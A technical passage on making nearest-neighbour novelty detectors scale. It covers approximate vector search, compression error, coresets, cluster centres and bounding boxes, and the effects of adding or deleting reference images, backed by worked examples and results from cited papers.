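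Leaving out logarithmic factors, the guaranteed query time fell from $d\,n^{1/(c-1)}$ in the 1998 paper to about $d\,n^{1/c^2}$ in later work (Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues, 2026, *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search*). For a billion references, $n^{1/c^2}$ is only 178 at $c=2$, but it is 27 million at $c=1.1$. A factor of 2 is far too loose for a novelty score, because the distances in the earlier Gaussian example were 64 for familiar inputs and 78 for very obvious novel ones.

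LSH also ignores how the data are distributed. *The Faiss Library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods that fit their partitions to the data do significantly better in practice.

### Inverted lists

An inverted file (IVF) fits its partitions by clustering. The program runs k-means, which divides the references into $K$ clusters around their means, and stores each cluster as a list. For a new image, it computes the distance to all $K$ means and then scans only the $P$ closest lists. If the lists are equally long, the number of distances is

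$$K+\frac{P\,n}{K},$$

which is smallest when $K=\sqrt{Pn}$. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images and $P=16$, this gives about 4,500 clusters and 9,100 distances per new image, less than 1% of a full scan. Raising $P$ improves recall and takes more time.

Real lists vary in length, and long ones add more to search time because they also tend to be searched more often. A larger $K$ also requires a larger $P$ for the same accuracy. Douze and colleagues found that the best $K$ for a billion image descriptors of 128 numbers each was roughly 15 to 20 times $\sqrt n$, or about half a million clusters. Search time grew as $n^{0.34}$ when the index had to find the true nearest neighbour for 90% of queries, and as $n^{0.45}$ for 99%, so searching ten times as much data took 2.2 and 2.8 times as long, respectively.

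### Navigable graphs

A graph index links each reference to a few dozen others. The search starts at some reference and keeps a list of the $L$ references closest to the query found so far. It repeatedly expands the closest unexpanded reference on the list, which means computing the query's distance to everything linked from that reference and updating the list. It stops once it has expanded everything on the list. A larger $L$ makes the search slower but less likely to get stuck in the wrong region.

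If a graph linked only nearest neighbours, a search would take many steps to cross the data, so the graph needs some longer links too. HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) gets these by stacking several graphs. The bottom one contains every reference point, and each higher one contains a smaller random sample. The search crosses the sparse upper graphs quickly and uses the closest point it finds in each as its starting point in the graph below.

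DiskANN builds a single graph and uses a rule to prune its links. To link a reference $v$, it considers candidates from nearest to farthest. After linking $v$ to $u$, it discards every other candidate $w$ for which $\alpha\,d(u,w)<d(v,w)$, because the search can reach $w$ through $u$. With $\alpha=1.2$, a candidate 3 units from $v$ is discarded if it is 2 units from $u$, but remains a candidate if it is 2.8 units from $u$.

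A graph with 64 four-byte links per reference image takes 256 bytes per image. That is much less than the 8,192 bytes of a 2,048-feature vector, but it comes to 256 GB for a billion images. DiskANN can therefore keep the graph on a solid-state drive. *OOD-DiskANN* (Jaiswal, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2022) reports that waiting for the drive typically takes more than half of DiskANN's search time.

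### Compressed vectors

Product quantisation shrinks the vectors. To compress 2,048 features to 256 bytes, a program splits each vector into 256 chunks of eight features. It runs k-means separately on each chunk to find 256 typical values, called centroids. It then replaces each chunk with the number of its nearest centroid, which fits in one byte. This reduces ImageNet's store from 10.5 GB to 0.33 GB.

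For a new image, the program computes the squared distance from each chunk to all 256 centroids for that chunk and stores the results in a table. This takes as much arithmetic as comparing the image with 256 full vectors. The program then estimates the squared distance to any reference by adding 256 numbers from the table, one per chunk. More chunks give better estimates but take more memory.

Douze and colleagues recommend graphs for up to about a million vectors if memory is plentiful. Above ten million, building the graph usually becomes the bottleneck, and they consider inverted lists the only option when the vectors have to be compressed to fit in memory. Large systems combine these methods. In their largest example, Douze and colleagues indexed 1.5 trillion vectors of 144 numbers each, compressed to 54 bytes per vector. The index has 10 million clusters and uses an HNSW graph to find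 the ones closest to a query. It takes up 83 TiB, and a search spread over 20 servers takes about one second.

Many systems also re-rank their results. They use compressed vectors to choose a shortlist, then compute exact distances to the references on it. A detector with $k=1{,}000$ needs a shortlist of more than 1,000 references.

### The effect of missed neighbours

LSH, inverted lists and graphs skip references, but if the vectors are uncompressed, the distances to the references they do examine are exact. Leaving references out of a set can never make its $k$-th smallest distance smaller. If $\tilde r_k(x)$ is the score from the approximate search, then

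$$\tilde r_k(x)\ \ge\ r_k(x).$$

At a fixed threshold, the detector therefore still flags every input that an exact search would flag. It misses no additional novel inputs, but it may raise more false alarms. (If the search returns fewer than $k$ references, the score should count as infinite.)

This allows exact decisions from an approximate index. As with early stopping, finding $k$ references within the threshold is enough to accept an input, so only the inputs that the index flags need a full scan. Poor recall adds full scans but doesn't change the decisions. In the previous section's early-stopping example, about 6% of all inputs would need a full scan, plus any extra false alarms from the index.

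Without the second scan, the size of the error depends on how the misses are distributed. If the search misses each true neighbour at random and has recall $\rho$, the $k$-th reference it finds is roughly the $(k/\rho)$-th nearest. By the radius law, the score then rises by a factor of about $\rho^{-1/m}$, where $m$ is the intrinsic dimension. The table uses $m=20$, $k=50$ and a threshold that gives 5% false alarms under exact search. It assumes that familiar scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of a tenth of their mean.

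| Search recall | Equivalent $k$ in an exact search | Rise in score | False alarms at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56 | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| 70% | 71 | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 100 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Missing neighbours at random has much the same effect as slightly increasing $k$, which rarely matters. Even a search that misses half the neighbours raises the score by only 3.5%, because in twenty dimensions the hundredth neighbour is barely farther away than the fiftieth.

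Recall can also be high when the scores are bad. With an average recall of 95%, every image might lose 5% of its neighbours, which would raise all scores by 0.3%. Or the search might work perfectly on 95% of images and end up in the wrong region for the other 5%. If those failures are unrelated to the true score, false alarms rise from 5% to 9.8%. Douze and colleagues call search accuracy an "intermediate goal", since the final result also depends on whether the distance suits the task. For a detector, the ratio $\tilde r_k/r_k$ on held-out familiar images, especially its largest values, is more informative than recall.

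### Recalibrating the threshold

The usual remedy for extra false alarms is to score held-out familiar images through the same index and set the threshold from those scores. This brings the false-alarm rate back to about 5%, whatever kind of error the index makes. If the index raises every score by the same factor, the recalibrated detector makes the same decisions as it would with exact search. Changing $P$, $L$ or the number of tables changes the errors, so the threshold then has to be set again.

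However, a higher threshold can let novel inputs through. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and have a mean of 1 for familiar images and 1.3 for novel ones. With exact search, a threshold of 1.164 limits false alarms to 5%, and the detector accepts 8.8% of novel images. Now suppose the index wrongly gives very high scores to 2% of each kind of image. These errors use up part of the 5% allowance for false alarms, so the recalibrated threshold rises to 1.187, and the detector accepts 12.7% of novel images.

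If the index failed on 6% of images, its average recall could still be 94%, but the threshold would have to lie among the scores of those images, and the detector would accept almost every novel image. Running a full scan on flagged inputs avoids this because the threshold from exact search can be kept.

### Errors from compression

Distances to compressed references can be too large or too small. Suppose two references on a line, at 0.9 and 1.1, are both replaced by their centroid, 1.0. A query at 0.5 is 0.4 from its nearest reference, but its estimated distance is 0.5. A query at 1.0 is 0.1 from both references, but its estimated distance is zero.

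Jaiswal and colleagues analyse this error one chunk at a time. If $q$ is a chunk of the query, $x$ the matching chunk of a reference and $\mu$ its centroid, then

$$\lVert q-x\rVert^2=\lVert q-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2-2\,(q-\mu)\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The program computes only the first term on the right. The second term is never negative. The third can have either sign, but it averages to zero over the references that share a centroid, because the centroid is their mean. Leaving out both terms therefore makes the estimated squared distances too small on average. The $k$-th neighbour rule adds to this bias, since the references with the smallest estimates tend to be those whose distances are underestimated.

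A scan of compressed vectors can thus make a novel input look familiar even at a fixed threshold, which missed neighbours alone can't do. Recalibration corrects the average bias but not the random part of the error. Re-ranking the shortlist with exact distances removes both, leaving only the error from true neighbours missing from the shortlist.

The error from compression is also bounded. If compression moves no reference by more than $e$, then by the triangle inequality no distance changes by more than $e$, and neither does the $k$-th smallest. After a full scan of the compressed vectors with threshold $t$, an exact search would flag any input that scored above $t+e$ and accept any that scored below $t-e$, so only the inputs in between need to be checked against the full vectors. Weber and colleagues' compressed scan, described in the previous section, relies on similar bounds.

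### Inputs far from the stored data

Novel inputs are by definition unlike the references, and such queries are known to be hard for most indexes. The evidence comes mainly from searching images with text. Networks such as CLIP place captions and images in different regions of the same feature space. Jaiswal and colleagues found that HNSW, IVF and DiskANN all took roughly ten times as long to reach the same recall on two text-to-image datasets as they did with image queries.

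The nearest neighbours of a distant query are often far from one another. They fall into many clusters, so an inverted-file search has to scan more lists. In a graph, few links connect them, so a search that finds one doesn't easily reach the rest.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RoarGraph*, measured this on three collections of 2.5 to 10 million vectors. On LAION, a set of captioned images from the web, an HNSW search had to visit 14,374 references to reach 95% recall when the queries were captions, but only 1,568 when they were images. The table compares text queries with queries of the same kind as the stored data. For queries of the same kind, scanning 50 clusters gave more than 97% recall on all three collections.

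| Collection | Median distance to nearest neighbour | Recall for text with 50 clusters | Search time with OOD-DiskANN's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-Image | 2.1 times as far | 91% | 3.9 times as long |
| LAION | 5.3 times as far | 20% | 5.3 times as long |
| WebVid (video) | 11.3 times as far | 52% | 10.0 times as long |

OOD-DiskANN, the subject of the last column, already includes a fix. While building the graph, it adds a sample of text queries, about 1% as many as there are references, and links each to its closest references. It then links references that are close to the same query and removes the queries. Together with better compression and a better layout on the drive, this cut average search time by up to 40%.

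RoarGraph builds its graph from sample queries. It links each query to its nearest references, uses these links to connect references directly to one another, then adds links so that the search can reach every reference. At 90% recall or more, it was 1.8 to 3.6 times as fast as existing graphs. A variant won the track for out-of-distribution queries in the 2023 Big-ANN competition for search methods on large datasets.

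A novelty detector needs neither repair for its novel inputs. A caption 5.3 times as far from the images as a typical image would be beyond any sensible threshold, so no search could find $k$ references within the threshold, and a recall of 20% would still give the right decision. The detector also avoids the tenfold slowdown, which comes from searching long enough to reach a recall it doesn't need. Better recall on novel inputs can only lower their scores and make them harder to detect.

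For extremely distant inputs, even the score is roughly right. *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations* (Indyk and Xu, 2023) contains a proof for inputs whose distance from the starting reference is more than twice the largest distance between any two references. The nearest reference must then be more than half as far from the input as the starting one, so the search starts with a distance less than twice the correct one.

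Unusual familiar images are a greater concern. A rare breed of dog in strange lighting may be just inside the threshold, with its few neighbours scattered over several clusters. If the index misses them, the detector raises a false alarm, or recalibration raises the threshold for everything else. Adding held-out familiar images to the graph as sample queries might help, but probably not much. Jaiswal and colleagues' graph made a negligible difference on advertising data whose queries closely resembled the stored vectors.

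### Worst cases for graphs

Graph searches can also fail on ordinary inputs. Indyk and Xu constructed simple two-dimensional datasets on which the graph methods HNSW, DiskANN and NSG take time proportional to the number of references. DiskANN's search can expand a tenth of the dataset before it finds any of the query's five nearest neighbours. A search that stopped sooner would overestimate the distance.

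They did prove a guarantee for a slower way of building DiskANN's graph, which considers every reference as a possible link for every other. If the data have low intrinsic dimension, the search quickly finds a reference at most about $(\alpha+1)/(\alpha-1)$ times as far away as the nearest one. That is 3 times as far for $\alpha=2$ and 11 times for $\alpha=1.2$, so the guarantee is little use for a novelty score. A simple version of the construction also takes time proportional to $n^3$ for $n$ references.

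Daliri and colleagues showed that no graph searched in this greedy way can guarantee a query time that grows more slowly than $n$ on all data, whatever the value of $c$. In their example, all references are at right angles to each other and have different lengths $a_1<a_2<\dots<a_n$. The squared distance between references $i$ and $j$ is $a_i^2+a_j^2$, so the shortest reference is the closest to all the others, the second shortest comes next, and so on. These short references are extreme cases of the hubs described earlier. If the query is an exact copy of one reference, the order of its distances to the others is the same whichever reference it copies, so those distances don't help the search locate the match. On average, the search has to compute distances to a fixed share of the dataset before it finds the matching reference.

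A detector that stops early could therefore score an exact copy of a training image as novel. The example needs as many dimensions as reference points, so real features can't match it exactly. Both papers accept that graph indexes work very well in practice, and Indyk and Xu recommend checking the quality of the results on each new dataset.

Adding nodes that are not references can remove this limit. Daliri and colleagues proved that a graph with suitable extra nodes can match an LSH guarantee. They also found that simply adding cluster means to DiskANN's graph improved its performance on several standard datasets. A detector that uses such a graph must exclude the extra nodes when it computes the $k$-th distance.

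### When an index starts to pay

An index adds some fixed work to each search, such as comparing the input with cluster means, so a full scan is faster for small reference sets. Douze and colleagues say partial search becomes important at around 10,000 vectors, but this number varies with the method and the hardware.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, measured a much later one. Their method decides whether an aircraft system is operating under conditions that its recorded data cover. Each stored point $i$ contributes a value $a_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 that falls with distance, and the combined familiarity of an input is

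$$1-\prod_i\big(1-a_i(x)\big).$$

To save time, one test used only the 512 stored points nearest to each input. On artificial data with five coordinates, this was faster than using all the points only when there were more than about 230,000. With 600,000 points, it reduced the time for 10,000 inputs from 3.17 to 1.52 seconds and changed 3.2% of the decisions. Using only the nearest 128 points took 0.63 seconds and changed 7.1%.

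Leaving out points can only lower the familiarity, so every changed decision relabelled a familiar input as novel, just as missed neighbours do. But the error rates don't carry over to the $k$-th neighbour distance, because this score adds up contributions from many points, while an exact $k$-th distance needs only the $k$ nearest. The crossover could also be quite different for image features, where each comparison involves hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of five. Christensen and colleagues used exact evaluation for all their other results.

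The experiments on text queries measured search recall and speed, which can't be converted into AUROC or FPR95 without knowing which inputs get the wrong scores. For a reference set the size of ImageNet, an engineer can easily measure how approximate search affects detection. An exact search for 10,000 test images takes 26 trillion multiply-adds, a little over a second of arithmetic for the graphics processor in the previous section. The engineer can then compute AUROC and FPR95 from the exact and approximate scores for the same familiar and novel images, and see which images are classified differently.

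## Storing fewer or smaller reference vectors

Storing fewer reference vectors, or fewer numbers for each one, saves memory and makes even an exact search faster. An approximate index also speeds up the search, but it usually keeps every reference.

### Random samples

The simplest way to shrink the reference set is to keep a random sample of it. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet references, about 12,800 vectors, and lowered $k$ from 1,000 to 10. The average FPR95 fell from 54.68% to 54.32% with standard training and rose from 38.47% to 39.18% with contrastive training. FPR95 changed by no more than 1.5 points on any test set. The time per image fell from about 10.3 ms to 7.04 ms, the same as for a score that needs no references. Storage shrinks from 10.5 GB to 0.1 GB.

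The radius law predicts this because $k/n$ stayed the same. A smaller $k$ makes the score noisier, but in twenty intrinsic dimensions the 32% variation in a count of 10 changes the distance by only about 1.6%.

With $k$ fixed, the law predicts that every distance would grow by a factor of $100^{1/20}\approx1.26$. Resetting the threshold would correct for this. But the law would not hold for $k=1{,}000$, because it assumes constant density among the nearest references. The 1% sample holds about 13 images per class, so the 1,000 nearest references would come from dozens of classes, and density is very unlikely to be constant across them.

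$k$ also can't be scaled below 1. For CIFAR-10, where Sun and colleagues used $k=50$, the smallest sample that preserves the ratio of $k$ to sample size is 2% of the training set, or 1,000 images.

### Greedy coresets

Random sampling works less well when some normal features are rare, as often happens in industrial inspection. Detectors in this field compare small patches of each image, and a product may have a single screw head or label among hundreds of plain patches. PatchCore, which Roth and colleagues introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), therefore selects its references to cover all the normal patches. In the paper's illustration, random sampling misses whole clusters that this selection keeps.

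The chosen subset is called a *coreset*. PatchCore takes patch vectors from the middle layers of a network trained on ImageNet and selects among them greedily:

1. Start with one patch vector.
2. For every other patch, find the distance to the closest vector selected so far.
3. Select the patch for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the coreset reaches the desired size.

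Let $\rho$ be the largest distance from any training patch to its closest selected patch. If $r_1(x)$ is the nearest-neighbour distance with all the patches and $\tilde r_1(x)$ the distance with the coreset, the triangle inequality gives

$$r_1(x)\ \le\ \tilde r_1(x)\ \le\ r_1(x)+\rho .$$

Therefore, no score can rise by more than $\rho$. *LUMIN* (2026), a paper on industrial inspection, notes that random selection gives no such bound.

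Greedy selection also gives a $\rho$ at most twice the smallest possible. Suppose it stops after $M$ selections, when the farthest remaining patch is at distance $\rho$ from its nearest selected patch. That patch and the $M$ selected ones are all at least $\rho$ apart. For any other set of $M$ representatives, two of these $M+1$ patches must share a nearest representative, which by the triangle inequality is at least $\rho/2$ from one of them.

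Greedy selection protects rare parts of the training data because it picks points far from those already chosen, but for the same reason it picks strays early, so it needs clean training data. In the example from the first section, the references are 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and the stray 5.0. Starting from 1.2, the procedure selects 5.0 next because it is the farthest away. With these two references, $\rho$ is 0.3, and the score of the query 2.2 rises from 0.7 to 1.0, the largest increase the bound allows. A 1% random sample would keep any given stray only 1% of the time.

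A coreset also thins crowded regions more than sparse ones, so distances to its members no longer track density, and the density argument for the $k$-th neighbour distance no longer applies. The uneven thinning still suits a detector that has to flag any patch unlike all normal patches.

Storing fewer vectors greatly reduces computation. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports that a product typically has 200 to 300 training images, which yield about 200,000 patch vectors in total, and that each new image has 784 patches. If each vector has 1,024 features, comparing every new patch with every stored vector takes about 160 billion multiply-adds per image. A 1% coreset reduces this to 1.6 billion, less than half of one pass through ResNet-50. The paper's method scores each patch by its mean distance to the nine nearest stored vectors, which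 reduces the influence of any one unrepresentative vector, and uses the highest patch score as the image's score.

Building the coreset is slower than sampling at random. Each selection requires one new distance for every patch, so choosing 2,000 from 200,000 takes 400 million distances. *LUMIN* gives a higher estimate, a full table of distances between all pairs of patches, which would have 40 billion entries here. By either estimate, the number of distances grows with the square of the number of patches when a fixed share of them is kept.

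PatchCore is still a common starting point. *Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection in the Medical Domain* (2025) builds on it for medical images. Recent industrial work mostly aims to reduce the memory or computation needed to build its reference set. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) notes that the standard method collects all the patch vectors before discarding any, so memory use peaks during training. It presents a version that keeps memory within a fixed limit as it processes the training images. *LUMIN* selects representative images before running the network on any of them, and a coreset can then reduce the number of patch vectors kept from those images.

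Other detectors for industrial inspection avoid the neighbour search. EfficientAD, for example, trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one on normal images, then looks for places where their outputs differ. It is designed to take a few milliseconds per image.

### Cluster centres and class means

A detector can store averages instead of selected real images. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) tested this on ImageNet with a score that has two parts. One part is the average cosine similarity between an image and its most similar references, computed using only the feature directions that barely affect the classifier's output. The other is a form of the energy score and uses no references. The table gives FPR95 for the combined score.

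| References | Near novelty | Far novelty |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy part only) | 56.4% | 29.3% |
| 10%, random | 52.6% | 14.3% |
| 1%, random | 55.0% | 15.6% |
| 1%, averages of training images | 54.8% | 14.5% |
| 0.1%, cluster centres from k-means | 54.4% | 14.8% |

The cluster centres did better than a random sample ten times as large. Compared with the 10% sample, they kept about 97% of the improvement from the references on far novelty, but only about half on near novelty. The larger loss on near novelty is plausible because averaging removes the detail that distinguishes close cases. However, the energy part accounts for much of the performance, so a plain neighbour score might lose more.

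For ImageNet, 0.1% is about 1,300 centres, not many more than the 1,000 class means that a Mahalanobis detector stores. With 2,048 features and four bytes per number, the means take up 8 MB and one shared covariance matrix takes up 17 MB. This total of 25 MB does not grow with the number of training images.

Such a compact summary works well only if each class roughly fits the shape it assumes. On the contrastive ImageNet network, a Mahalanobis detector called SSD+ accepted 63.2% of novel images, while the neighbour score with a 1% sample accepted 39.2%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to SSD+'s assumption that every class is Gaussian, which becomes less realistic with many varied classes. A statistical test also rejected normality for their features, although with enough data such a test rejects even harmless deviations. However, Janiak and colleagues found that normalised Mahalanobis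 distance outperformed nearest neighbours on twelve transformers, so the method that stores more is not always more accurate.

Storing several centres per class is a compromise between storing one mean per class and storing every training vector. Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues, in *Large Scale Metric Learning for Distance-Based Image Classification*, used several centres to improve a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. With a trained metric, their classifier beat nearest neighbours on ImageNet even with one mean per class. Using means to tell known classes apart is easier than using them to detect novelty, though, because classification depends only on the order of the distances to the means.

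### Bounding boxes

Unlike a centre, a box records how far a cluster extends in each direction. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) divides each class of n images into about √n clusters and stores the smallest and largest value of each feature in every cluster. To score a new image, the method counts the features that fall outside each box of the predicted class and takes the lowest count. Another version adds up how far outside the box the features lie.

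Suppose a cluster's first feature runs from 0.1 to 0.4 and its second from 0.5 to 0.9. An image with features 0.5 and 0.7 has a count of 1 and an excess of 0.1. If the cluster runs diagonally between two corners of the box, the other two are empty, but an image there still scores zero. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore use a clustering method that favours compact, rounded clusters.

Counting violations matters because even familiar images fall outside some of the limits. An ImageNet class of 1,281 images gives 35 clusters of about 36 images each. Another image from the same cluster has a 2 in 37 chance of being the new minimum or maximum on any one feature, so the expected number of violations over 2,048 features is about 110. The original bounding-box detector accepted an image only if it lay entirely inside a box, so with this many features it would reject nearly everything.

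The next table compares the AUROC of boxes and nearest neighbours on the same trained networks. The box scores in the middle column use only the penultimate features, as the neighbour score does. Those in the last column also use summaries of earlier layers, such as the share of positions at which each feature is active.

| Test | Nearest neighbours | Boxes, penultimate layer | Boxes, several layers |
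|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.6% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 93.0% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.2% | 79.6% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 82.4% | 83.5% | 88.0% |

On the same layer, box and neighbour scores differ by at most about a point. The larger gains on far novelty come from the additional layers, which a neighbour score could also use. On near novelty for CIFAR-100, the extra layers made the result worse. Using more clusters also lowered it slightly, perhaps because the extremes of a small cluster are unreliable.

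On ImageNet, Yahiaoui and colleagues got a larger improvement by averaging the count over all classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. This lowered FPR95 on far novelty from 34.8% to 22.4%, compared with 34.1% for nearest neighbours. The averaged score uses the classifier's confidence as well as distance, so the boxes alone don't account for the improvement.

Boxes are quick to build and use. For CIFAR-100, building them took 60 seconds, including 46 seconds to run the network, and scoring the whole test set took 0.8 seconds, plus 4 seconds to run the network. Boxes save less memory than a 1% random sample does. With 35 boxes per class and two limits per feature, ImageNet needs about 0.57 GB, five times as much as the sample.

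### Fewer numbers per image

Shortening the vectors saves memory and arithmetic in the same proportion. Sarafijanovic-Djukic and Davis replaced the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image with 128 numbers from an autoencoder trained on familiar images. Their design reached an AUROC of 69.6% on CIFAR-10, while a conventional autoencoder, which compresses the image directly into 128 numbers, reached 60.6%, hardly better than raw pixels.

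The autoencoder combines filters of several sizes and describes the image on a 4 by 4 grid, with 128 numbers at each position. It then averages over the 16 positions to produce a single vector of 128 numbers. Averaging probably makes the vector less sensitive to where an object appears. The drawback is that a small defect in one position changes the average by only a sixteenth as much as it changes the numbers at that position.

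They then applied product quantisation, which reduced each vector from 512 bytes to 16. The compressed search was about four times as fast as an exact one. Accuracy fell noticeably when they used fewer than three bits per chunk of a vector, but the number of chunks mattered much less. They suggest that compression may even help by smoothing out small variations among the training images.

A linear projection can also shorten existing features. Mensink and colleagues train a matrix $W$ with few rows and measure

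$$d_W(x,y)=\lVert Wx-Wy\rVert^2 ,$$

so the detector only has to store $Wx$ for each reference. Going from 2,048 to 128 numbers would reduce the full ImageNet store to 0.66 GB, and a 1% sample of it to under 7 MB. But they train $W$ to separate the known classes, so it can discard exactly the information that would reveal a new one, as in feature collapse. Keeping the directions of greatest variance carries a similar risk, since Janiak and colleagues found that the least variable directions can be the most useful.

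### Familiar groups that disappear

Subsampling is most likely to hurt small but legitimate groups. Suppose 100 of ImageNet's training images show an unusual but correctly labelled type of object. A 1% random sample contains none of them 37% of the time. When that happens, new images of this type have no close references, and a detector using $k=1$ may flag them as novel.

Sun and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out. With $k=1{,}000$, the detector already scores such a group badly on the full reference set, because the group has only 100 images. With the 1% sample and $k=10$, the group has about one reference, which is again fewer than $k$. In both cases the score depends on the distance to other groups. Subsampling with a proportionally smaller $k$ therefore preserves this weakness, and we can learn little about rare groups from a small change in the average.

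Average scores can also hide a complete failure on a small group. If a group makes up 0.5% of familiar inputs and the detector flags the whole group, the overall false-alarm rate rises by at most half a percentage point and the AUROC falls by no more than that. Resetting the threshold then removes the rise in the overall false-alarm rate. An engineer therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate separately for each known group, such as each class, camera or product variant. Even 20 held-out images per group would reveal a serious problem, since the detector should flag only about one.

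If the groups are known, the simplest remedy is to sample a minimum number of references from each. Greedy selection can keep references from groups that nobody has listed, but only if the training data contain few images that don't belong, because distance alone cannot distinguish a mislabelled image from a rare familiar one.

### When more references do harm

Ting and colleagues argued in 2017 that nearest-neighbour anomaly detectors can get worse as the reference set grows. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects many other cases in which more data fails to improve a learning method.

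A novelty detector can work better with fewer reference vectors if the training set contains examples that don't belong and $k$ does not grow with the size of the set. Suppose 50,000 training images of animals include 50 lorries by mistake. With $k=1$ and the full set, every new lorry has a close reference and looks familiar. A random sample of 500 images contains no lorries about 60% of the time, and the detector then flags new lorries as novel, so the smaller set is better at detecting them on average.

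Increasing $k$ reverses the result. With $k=100$ and the full set, the 50 stray lorries are too few to make up all of a new lorry's nearest neighbours, so the detector still catches it. The equivalent setting for the sample is $k=1$, which fails whenever the 500 sampled vectors include a lorry, as they do about 40% of the time. A large reference set with a large $k$ is therefore the safer choice if memory allows.

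With clean data, extra references usually help. Familiar images get closer neighbours, while a novel image in an empty region never gets a neighbour closer than the edge of the familiar data, so the gap between the two distances widens. If familiar images occasionally occur in that region, both distances shrink by about the same factor, and the extra references help little when $k$ is fixed.

### Adding and deleting images

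Training sets change, for example when a factory introduces a new part or a person asks a company to delete their photograph. The table compares the storage methods for ImageNet with 2,048 features per image.

| Stored references | Size | To add an image | To delete an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors | 10.5 GB | Append its vector | Remove its vector |
| Random 1% | 0.1 GB | Include it with the right probability | Usually nothing; otherwise replace its vector |
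| Greedy 1% | 0.1 GB | Include it if it is far from the others | If selected, choose again from the full data |
| Bounding boxes | 0.57 GB | Widen a box where needed | Recompute the box from its other members |
| Means and one covariance | 25 MB | Update the averages | Subtract its contribution |

Mensink and colleagues chose neighbour and class-mean methods partly because new images and classes can be added with almost no computation, although they recommend retraining the metric from time to time. Adding images can also leave the detector's threshold too high. If the reference set doubles and $k$ stays the same, distances in twenty dimensions should fall by 3.4% under the radius law. With the spread of familiar scores assumed in the previous section, the false-alarm rate would drop from 5% to about 2%, and the detector would accept more novel images. Doubling $k$ as well avoids this.

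A program can keep a random sample of images up to date without revisiting older ones. *LUMIN* mentions a 1985 method by Vitter for this. To maintain $M$ references, the program keeps the first $M$ images. It then accepts the $i$-th image with probability $M/i$, and each accepted image replaces a randomly chosen reference. At every point, each image seen so far has the same chance of being in the sample.

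Deleting a training image is easy if the greedy coreset procedure never selected it, because the procedure would have made the same choices without that image. Removing a selected vector leaves the images around it without a representative, and finding a new one requires the full data.

Yahiaoui and colleagues list easy updating as an advantage of boxes, but this applies mainly to adding images. A box built from 36 images with 2,048 features each has 4,096 limits, so each image sets about 114 of them on average. Deleting an image therefore almost always requires recalculating some limits from the remaining images. Adding images can only widen a box, so one mislabelled image can loosen it permanently.

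A class mean is the easiest summary to correct. If $\mu$ is the mean of $N$ vectors, the mean without $x$ is

$$\mu'=\frac{N\mu-x}{N-1},$$

and a similar formula applies to the covariance. The program has to recompute $x$ from the image, so it must do this before the company deletes the photograph.

Storing averages also gives some privacy, because an individual image is harder to reconstruct from a cluster centre than from its own feature vector, as Zöngür and colleagues point out. But there is no formal guarantee. The centre of a cluster with one member is that member's vector, and unusual images are the most likely to end up alone. Greedy coresets also favour unusual images, and store their vectors unchanged. Even when a class is large, anyone who knows $N$ and has the class mean from before and after an image was deleted can solve the formula above for $x$, the deleted image's feature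 vector.

Correcting the reference set after deleting an image doesn't remove that image's influence on the network. If the features come from a classifier trained on the same photographs, its weights still depend on the deleted image, and so does every stored vector. Using a fixed network trained on other data avoids this problem, because the company's images then affect only the reference set and the threshold.
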